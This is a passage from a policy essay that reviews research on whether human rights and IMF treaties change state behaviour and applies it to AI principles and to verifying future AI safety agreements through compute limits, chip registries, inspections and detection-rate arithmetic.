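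These figures probably overstate any harm from ratifying. Ratifications and the number of states graded as repressive both rose over the period, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui allowed for differences between years, the link between treaties and repression halved and was no longer statistically significant. Monitors may also have become stricter over the period, as the dispute over human rights scores suggests. To check whether ratifying drew more attention to a country, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui compared State Department reports on 15 states from before and after ratification, and found no systematic increase in coverage of torture.

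Their more hopeful finding was that states repressed less when their citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations, and the result held after allowing for differences between years. They argue that activists can use a treaty's language even against governments that ratified it for show. But a government that lets its citizens join hundreds of such organisations is probably more tolerant to begin with, and controlling for democracy may not fully account for that.

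### Who can use a promise

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons argued that treaties work through a country's own people, when those people have both a reason to demand a right and some chance of getting it. Citizens of a stable democracy already have most of the rights in a treaty, so they have little reason to organise around it. People in a stable autocracy have strong reason to organise, but the government can crush them. She therefore expected the largest effects in countries between the two, particularly those in political transition.

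Simmons tested her explanation on rights including fair trials, freedom from torture, women's employment and child labour. She used statistics to look for broad patterns and case studies to see whether people had used the treaties. The case studies followed campaigns against torture in Chile and Israel and for women's rights in Japan and Colombia. In *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2012) conceded that no one indicator or story proves the case, but called the combined evidence "pretty compelling". She also cited later research by Geoff Dancy and Kathryn Sikkink that linked treaty commitments to more human rights litigation in national courts, the kind of step her explanation requires.

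Researchers disagree about which countries improve after ratifying human rights treaties. Neumayer, in *Do International Human Rights Treaties Improve Respect for Human Rights?*, found that ratification rarely helps under all conditions, and that improvement is typically more likely in more democratic countries. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found much the same pattern in democracies as in autocracies.

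This disagreement matters for AI because most of the governments that endorsed the OECD's principles run stable democracies, where Simmons expects little change. Her reasoning may not apply to AI, however. Voters in those countries have had fair trials for generations, but many welfare claimants have never had a right to know that a model scored them, so they have something to demand. Often, though, they don't know that a model was used.

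AI principles also differ from treaties in legal status. Simmons relies on treaties partly because some national courts will enforce them, but those courts won't enforce the OECD's text. She accepts that promises without legal force can also raise expectations. The usual example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the Soviet bloc accepted human rights language that dissidents then quoted to their governments in protest. So such promises can have effects, but only if somebody knows about them and is willing to use them.

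### Do treaties constrain states or screen them?

The sharpest dispute about cause and effect concerns monetary rather than human rights commitments. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that accept Article VIII of its founding agreement commit not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions such as imports. In 2000 Simmons estimated that accepting the article made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

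von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, looked at what the same states had done before they signed. About four years before signing, 70% of them restricted payments, and the share then fell to 31%. A state within four years of signing already behaved like one that had signed. The IMF had encouraged members to lift their restrictions first and accept the article afterwards, so the signature may mostly have identified governments that had already changed.

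Von Stein then tried to remove the influence of factors that can't be measured, such as a government's commitment to open markets. She jointly modeled which states sign and, separately for signatories and non-signatories, which states restrict payments. The model allowed the unmeasured causes of signing and restricting to be related. The effect of signing fell to 13 points for states that had imposed restrictions the previous year, and to almost nothing for the others.

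Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. Governments that don't intend to comply will mostly stay out, and those that join then have a reputation to protect. They also attributed most of the difference between the estimates to other choices in von Stein's model, such as how it handled time. When they removed her correction for unmeasured causes, the estimated effect rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points, about half of the original estimate of 27.

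Their own method was matching, which pairs each signatory with a similar state that did not sign. They started with 66 signatories and found matches for 42 to 47 of them, depending on how they filled in missing data. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches (95% interval: 4 to 43).

Matching can balance only the factors researchers have measured, and here it probably also changed which states they were studying. In one of their matched datasets, 66% of the signatories were still restricting payments the year before they signed, about twice the share von Stein reported for all signatories. Many states that had already reformed seem to have dropped out because there was no similar non-signatory to match them with. The 24-point effect may be right for states that signed before they finished reforming, but too high for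 a typical signatory.

Simmons and Hopkins also count early reforms as part of the treaty's effect, arguing that a government that lifts its restrictions in order to join is responding to the treaty. Von Stein thought this unlikely, partly because the IMF seldom stressed the legal commitment until restrictions were nearly gone, and partly because some states brought restrictions back after signing.

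The IMF's Article VIII could screen states because joining was difficult. Governments can endorse AI principles such as the OECD's without changing any of their systems, so their signatures are weaker evidence of their intentions than IMF members' signatures were.

### Which AI commitments allow a comparison?

UNESCO's recommendation is the hardest to study because its members adopted it on the same day in 2021. If governments treated welfare claimants better in 2024 than in 2020, a researcher would have almost no non-members to compare them with. The United States and Israel were outside UNESCO at the time, but two countries are too few, and both had other reasons to differ. Countries have since carried out UNESCO's readiness assessments at different times, so a researcher could study the effect of those assessments, though only among governments that volunteered for one.

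The OECD's principles are only a little better for testing this. Forty-two countries adopted them in May 2019, and only five or six have joined since, too few for a useful comparison. China, India and Russia are a poor comparison too, because they made nearly the same promise through the G20 a month later. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation, which includes rules on automated decisions, had taken effect only a year before the principles, so a study that began in 2019 could easily credit the OECD with changes that this law caused.

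The Council of Europe's AI treaty offers the best opportunity to test whether signing changes what governments do, because states have been signing it at different times since September 2024 and will probably ratify it at different times too. It isn't in force yet, so researchers can still collect evidence of how governments behave before it is. The main AI scorecards do not compare countries before and after they joined an agreement, and there may be no such study yet of any AI agreement.

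### A study of early and late joiners

A study could test whether benefits agencies that run fraud models meet the treaty's duty to give people enough information to contest a decision. The outcome, measured for each country and year, would be the share of letters about stopped payments that meet all three indicators in the rubric for the welfare-fraud model. The researcher would request a random sample of each year's letters about claims that a model had flagged.

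Old letters are dated, so the same two people can code all of them at once, in mixed order and with the dates and countries hidden as far as possible. Gradually tightening coding standards then can't create a false trend, as they can in annual scores.

Suppose ten countries ratify in 2027 and ten others wait until after 2030. The late group provides the estimate of what would have happened without the treaty. States that never join would be a worse comparison, since von Stein found that future signatories of Article VIII differed from permanent outsiders long before they signed. Here are some invented results:

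| Share of letters that pass | 2022 | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that ratify in 2027 | 8% | 20% | 45% |
| Countries that ratify after 2030 | 9% | 15% | 30% |

The standard calculation, called difference-in-differences, subtracts one group's change from the other's:

effect = (45 − 20) − (30 − 15) = 10 percentage points

The late group improved by 15 points without ratifying, so a researcher who looked only at the early group would have been wrong to credit the treaty with all of that group's 25-point improvement.

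The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if none of the countries had ratified. Nobody can check this for the years after 2027, but the trends already differed between 2022 and 2026, when the early group gained 12 points and the late group gained 6. If that difference would have continued anyway, it accounts for 6 of the 10 points and the treaty accounts for the other 4.

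Some of the early group's faster progress before 2027 might be preparation for joining, as Simmons and Hopkins argued about the IMF. If all of it was, the comparison should start in 2022, and the effect is (45 − 8) − (30 − 9), or 16 points. The estimate from the same letters is therefore 4, 10 or 16 points, depending on why the early group was already improving. Interviews and dated ministry documents could help explain that improvement, but more letters would not.

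The researcher should also collect letters about payments that officials stopped without using a model. If those letters improved as much in the early group as the letters about payments stopped using a model, the likely cause is a general effort to write better letters. The main comparison has to end when the late group ratifies, because that group can no longer be used to estimate what happens without the treaty.

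### Few countries and poor records

Only twenty individual states have signed the treaty, and the smallest, such as Andorra, may have no fraud model to study. Adding EU countries would increase the number, but the EU's AI Act takes effect in stages over the same years, and its effects would be hard to separate from the treaty's.

Even twenty suitable countries would be few. Suppose the four-year change in the share of good letters varies between countries with a standard deviation of 15 points. With ten countries in each group, the standard error of the estimated effect is:

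15 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 6.7 points

The 95% interval is then about 14 points either way, so an estimate of 10 would be compatible with anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 24. Reading ten times as many letters in each country would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between countries. The treaty would need to raise the share by nearly 20 points for a study of this size to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

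The other limitation is that outcome data are scarce. The Global Index and most registers go back only a few years and contain little about how agencies treat the people their systems affect. Archived letters go back further, but agencies delete old files, and some will refuse to release any letters.

Refusals could distort the result as well as shrink the sample. A government that ratifies must set up an independent oversight body, which might press a secretive agency to release letters for the first time. If those letters are bad, the country's average falls just after it joins, so the treaty appears to have done harm. The researcher can reduce this problem by comparing only agencies that supplied letters for every year.

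Comparing countries that signed with countries that didn't misses any effect that reaches both groups. Hathaway made this point about human rights treaties, which may have raised standards everywhere, including in countries that never ratified them. AI principles could spread the same way. The OECD's definition of AI has already spread through the Council of Europe's treaty.

Researchers can look for some kinds of evidence before 2030. If AI principles change conduct in the way Simmons describes, people must be using them in court filings, parliamentary questions, ombudsmen's reports and campaign letters. Researchers could count how often such documents cite the OECD's principles or the treaty, then follow a few cases to see whether an agency changed its practice in response. A ministry memo that ordered new letters because of the treaty would be good evidence of an effect in that ministry,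 even if the comparison between countries were inconclusive.

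## What does this imply for verifying future AI safety agreements?

A government's own AI is hard to check because there is so much of it in so many places, and most of it runs on ordinary computers. Researchers who worry about the most powerful AI models have proposed agreements that would instead limit a few very large activities, usually training runs. In a training run, a developer produces a new model by processing huge amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. Few organisations can afford one, and the buildings and electricity it needs are hard to hide.

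Rules about computing power are also easier to write than rules about fairness or transparency. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons: large training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, governments can restrict who buys the chips, and the number of arithmetic operations is a rough measure of what a model can do. Two inspectors with the same complete records should get about the same count of operations, while two coders judging respect for human rights may not agree on what to look for.

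The world has about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI used in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Nobody could give similar figures for the fraud models in benefits offices.

### What the proposals would count

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risks, compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Four would ban training above a set amount of computation, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The strictest, a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would also require monitoring of clusters of more than about 16 leading chips.

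The size of the limit matters because a low limit is much harder to police. Researchers often measure computing power in H100s, Nvidia chips that each perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that during training. Ten thousand H100s would reach 10²⁵ operations in about a month, and a thousand would take about ten months.

Seven of the eight proposals include a registry that records where each chip is. This is plausible because a few companies dominate the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training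 run over many sites.

Six proposals for verification include satellite images. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. One program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. A party could therefore use a site that satellites would probably miss to break a limit of 10²⁴ operations in one month, or 10²⁵ in ten months.

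Electricity records can reveal a large load that hardly varies between day and night, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories can produce the same pattern as AI training. Ansari found no published figure for how often power monitoring wrongly identifies a site as training AI.

Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to know what the chips did. The operator could log every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample on a computer that both sides trust. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, and inspectors confirm what the chips were doing for 80% of a month. The remaining 20% is enough for about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, so this site alone can't have broken a limit of 10²⁵ operations. Five such sites could have broken it if the operator combined their unexplained hours in one run.

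The other main sources of information are people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six largely independent ways to verify compliance, including whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The other three are security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use.

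### Which methods are ready?

| Method | What it would check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site visits | Number of chips at a site, and whether any have left | Ready |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Undeclared sites and false declarations | Ready, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Trade records | Shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment | Ready |
| Satellite images | Data centres above about 10 megawatts | Ready, but weak against deliberate hiding |
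| Power monitoring | Large, steady loads | Ready for rough detection |
| Chip registry | Owner and location of each chip | Needs engineering but no new science |
| Rerunning logged training | Whether a run happened as declared | Needs research |
| Network taps | Data that passes between chips | Needs research |
| Meters inside chips | Operations each chip performs | Needs 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |

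The ratings come mostly from Ansari, who assessed 20 mechanisms and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. Research on network taps, for example, is still at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents only a schematic design for a device that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking.

Scher and Thiergart think governments could start without the missing technology if they allowed enough access. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the most advanced AI development, so Scher and Thiergart have a reason to be optimistic about enforcing one. But they also say most of the methods they studied need years of research, and Ansari also rates physical inspection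 as ready.

### Declaration, detection and challenge

Arms-control treaties usually combine several kinds of checks. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, states declare their stocks and relevant factories, inspectors visit the declared sites, and each state watches the others with its own intelligence services. Any party can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site where it suspects a violation. The table matches these checks with the records researchers already use to study government AI.

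| Arms-control element | In an AI safety agreement | Nearest equivalent for government AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Parties list their chips, data centres and large training runs | Registers |
| Independent detection | Satellites, power data, chip sales and intelligence | Procurement records, trade data and leaks |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors visit a site that another party names | Audits |

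AI registers are weak declarations, because a government usually decides alone what to leave out. A treaty declaration goes to other governments, some of them hostile, which can compare it with their own intelligence. Failing to declare a data centre would also breach the treaty, whatever its chips were used for. Defence is a harder problem, because registers and many AI principles exempt it. A safety agreement with the same exemption would let a party avoid its rules by moving its largest training runs to a military site.

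Trade data should work better for chips than for surveillance software. Customs codes don't identify facial recognition, but Ansari cites research that used existing codes to trace semiconductor shipments, including through intermediary countries. States can restrict trade records, as China did with its procurement databases, but they can't stop satellites from photographing their buildings.

The parallel does not extend to use. A contract for a fraud model at least names its purpose, but the same chips can run a chatbot in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon. Comparing overlapping lists would not help much either, since a state that hid a site would keep it off all of them. Production figures are more useful. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search, which limits the size of any hidden cluster. That limit is very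 high, but no equivalent exists for government AI systems.

Audits are the poorest match because an audit office works for the state it audits, and a rival government is unlikely to trust its findings. Six of the eight proposals therefore include challenge inspections, but states may not use them. No state requested one in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, probably because a request amounts to a public accusation. Routine visits are more likely to happen because they don't imply wrongdoing.

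### How much is an alarm worth?

Any monitoring system will sometimes accuse an honest party. Suppose 200 governments and companies have accepted a limit, and 5% of them, or 10, are cheating. Monitoring catches 80% of the cheats and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 8 cheats and 19 honest parties, so only about 30% of the flags are real:

0.05 × 0.80 / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 0.30

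Most of the flags are false because honest parties far outnumber cheats. If 40% of a government's AI systems breached a principle, as in the invented register, 84% of the flags from the same monitoring would be real. An inspector under a safety agreement that most parties obey should therefore expect a flag to have an innocent explanation, even though a researcher who studies government AI can take one fairly seriously.

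A flag under the safety agreement therefore justifies a question or a visit, but not a penalty. If a second, independent check with the same error rates examined the 27 flagged parties, it would flag about 6 of the 8 cheats and 2 of the 19 honest parties again, so about 77% of the parties flagged twice would be cheats. However, requiring both flags would catch only 64% of all cheats, compared with 80% for a single check.

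Time can help inspectors find a hidden site. If the chance of discovery is 30% each year, and each year is independent, the chance of discovery within five years is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

The years may not be independent, because a site that escaped detection once may escape it again for the same reason. Suppose half of the hidden sites are poorly concealed and have a 50% chance of discovery each year, while the other half are well concealed and have a 10% chance. The average chance in the first year is still 30%, but after five years monitors would have found only 69% of all the sites and 41% of the well-concealed ones.

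Five years may also be far too long. At a rate of 30% a year, a training run that lasted four months would have an 11% chance of being discovered before it finished. The developer could then copy the model elsewhere, so a later discovery might lead to a penalty but couldn't undo the violation. The Dutch benefits office used its fraud model for about seven years, which gave journalists and regulators many chances to discover it.

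A deliberate cheat will also choose the route least likely to be detected. Baker and colleagues point out that the overall chance of detection is therefore roughly that of the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden sites, a cheat would build a hidden site, so averaging the two rates would overstate the chance of detection.

### What sixteen companies promised the White House

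Inspectors also need a clear rule to check against. The best evidence on how much wording matters comes from companies. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

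Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. If each of them answered yes about 53% of the time, as in the final scores, they would have agreed on about half the scores by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.51. That is "moderate" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale, though Wang and colleagues call it substantial. They name vague wording as a main source of the disagreements.

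Their examples support this. Every company met the indicator on reporting its models' capabilities, which is easy to check and helps to promote them. By contrast, the White House did not define "advancing privacy" or "protecting children", which the companies had promised to work on. Meta earned the point on children for partnering with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Companies averaged 92% on the promise to label AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that make neither got full marks. The eight that do make them averaged 84%.

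Companies scored only 17% on their promise to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept its promise. But the companies hadn't promised to publish how they protect the weights, and a full description might help a thief. Under the rubric for welfare letters, most of these zeros would count as undetermined. Unlike a public scorecard, an inspector bound by confidentiality could settle such cases.

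Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would be enough to show they were met, fit each company's role, and give the public a way to check, such as a report after six months.

The 2024 Seoul summit offers a clearer example because one set of promises there had both a deadline and a very vague limit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that sixteen companies pledged not to develop or deploy AI systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that more organisations joined later.

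When the deadline came, anyone could check whether a company had published a framework. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, tracked the signatories and concluded that most of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, "failed to live up to every component of the promise". That probably means they missed at least one component, but it could mean they missed all of them. The promise to mitigate risks sufficiently is much harder to check, because a company that releases a model can always say it judged the risks acceptable.

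### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The most important official steps of 2026 also mix clear and vague promises. In September, President Trump and President Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Chinese state media gave the same account (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Before the November meeting, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In September, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

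The incident channel is fairly easy to verify, since each government can find out whether the other answers. It is harder to verify that either has kept its promise to use the channel. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed definition of a serious incident, a government that stayed silent could say that nothing serious had happened.

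Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails. Bessent then said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that more than a week later, neither side had explained how this would work.

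Requiring a person to be "involved" in the decision sets a very low standard, since an officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets met it. Neither government could tell from outside whether the other's officers meet even that standard, because a strike looks the same whether or not a person approved it.

The same month, Chinese, American and other researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims", but adds that finding arrangements both would accept will take more research and testing.

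### One clause, written twice

Suppose the two governments wanted to go beyond exchanging best practices on testing. A first draft might say:

*The Parties will ensure that advanced AI models undergo appropriate safety testing before release.*

Neither government could show that the other had broken this. The draft doesn't specify which models are advanced, which tests are appropriate or who should run them, and a developer could use a model inside its own company for years without releasing it. A checkable version might say:

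1. *Each Party shall notify the Secretariat at least 30 days before anyone under its jurisdiction, including its armed forces, starts to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. All training that contributes to the same model counts towards the total.*
2. *Before anyone outside the development team uses the model, a laboratory listed in Annex A shall run the tests in Annex B, and the Party shall send the results to the Secretariat.*
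3. *The developer shall keep records of chip use and electricity use for three years.*
4. *Inspectors may visit any declared site, and any other site that a Party names in writing, with 72 hours' notice. Refusing entry is a breach.*

Most of the evidence now comes from dated documents or site visits. Inspectors can compare the notification with the chip and electricity records, and nobody has to judge whether a test was appropriate, because the negotiators have already chosen the tests. A Party could delete files in the 72 hours but could hardly remove 10,000 chips. If a Party refuses entry, the others don't need to prove what was inside.

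The new wording creates other problems. Counting all the training for a model stops a developer from splitting a run in two, but not from training a small model on a larger model's outputs, or from making a model more capable by giving it more computing power when it answers. Algorithms also improve, so a limit of 10²⁵ operations will let through more capable models each year unless the Parties can lower it. Countries that want the agreement to be easy to meet could fill Annex B with tests that every current model passes, which would make the agreement as shallow as most AI promises so far.

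Baker and colleagues stress that verifying compliance with a technical rule is separate from showing that the rule reduces the risk. Even with a well-chosen list, a Party could follow all four paragraphs faithfully and still release a dangerous model, a case of what Bromley and Powell called means–ends decoupling. The intent of the vague draft would at least have covered that model. Negotiators could keep the vague sentence as the clause's stated purpose and use it when they revise the tests.

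### Is strict verification premature or too intrusive?

One argument for delaying a treaty is that the tools for verifying it are immature. Ansari's ratings suggest that governments signing one now could not verify what happens inside a chip. Scher and Thiergart, who favour verification, accept that the science of testing models is in its early stages, so a treaty could commit governments to the wrong tests. A country that is ahead in AI may also see little reason to accept limits that its rivals might evade.

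Others may object more to inspectors' access than to the timing. Data centres hold trade secrets, personal data and sometimes military work, and inspectors could be spies. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power. Some proposals include switches that would disable chips remotely, and Ansari expects many states to refuse to give anyone that much leverage.

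Supporters of early action reply that if governments wait for verification tools to mature before funding them, the chip supply chain may have changed by then. Meters inside chips would take about five and a half to eight years to develop and spread, by the estimates Ansari cites, and they are practical only while a few companies make almost all the chips. Governments could fund research and trials without agreeing to any limit.

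To protect privacy, Baker and colleagues would restrict checks to activities that use thousands of chips, which would exempt universities and most businesses. They would also use technology that lets inspectors confirm a claim without seeing the model or its data. Much of that technology doesn't exist yet, so early verification would depend on physical access, as Scher and Thiergart propose. Verification that started today would therefore be more intrusive than verification that started after years of research.

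The objection about timing seems right for any rule that depends on knowing what a chip computed, but wrong for rules about how many chips a party has and where they are. Counting chips also reveals much less than rerunning a training job. Before agreeing on any limit, the United States and China could each let the other's inspectors into one civilian data centre to count the chips and read the electricity meter. The inspectors would learn roughly how much computing power the site had but nothing about the models on it. Both governments would also learn how often an honest site sets off a false alarm.
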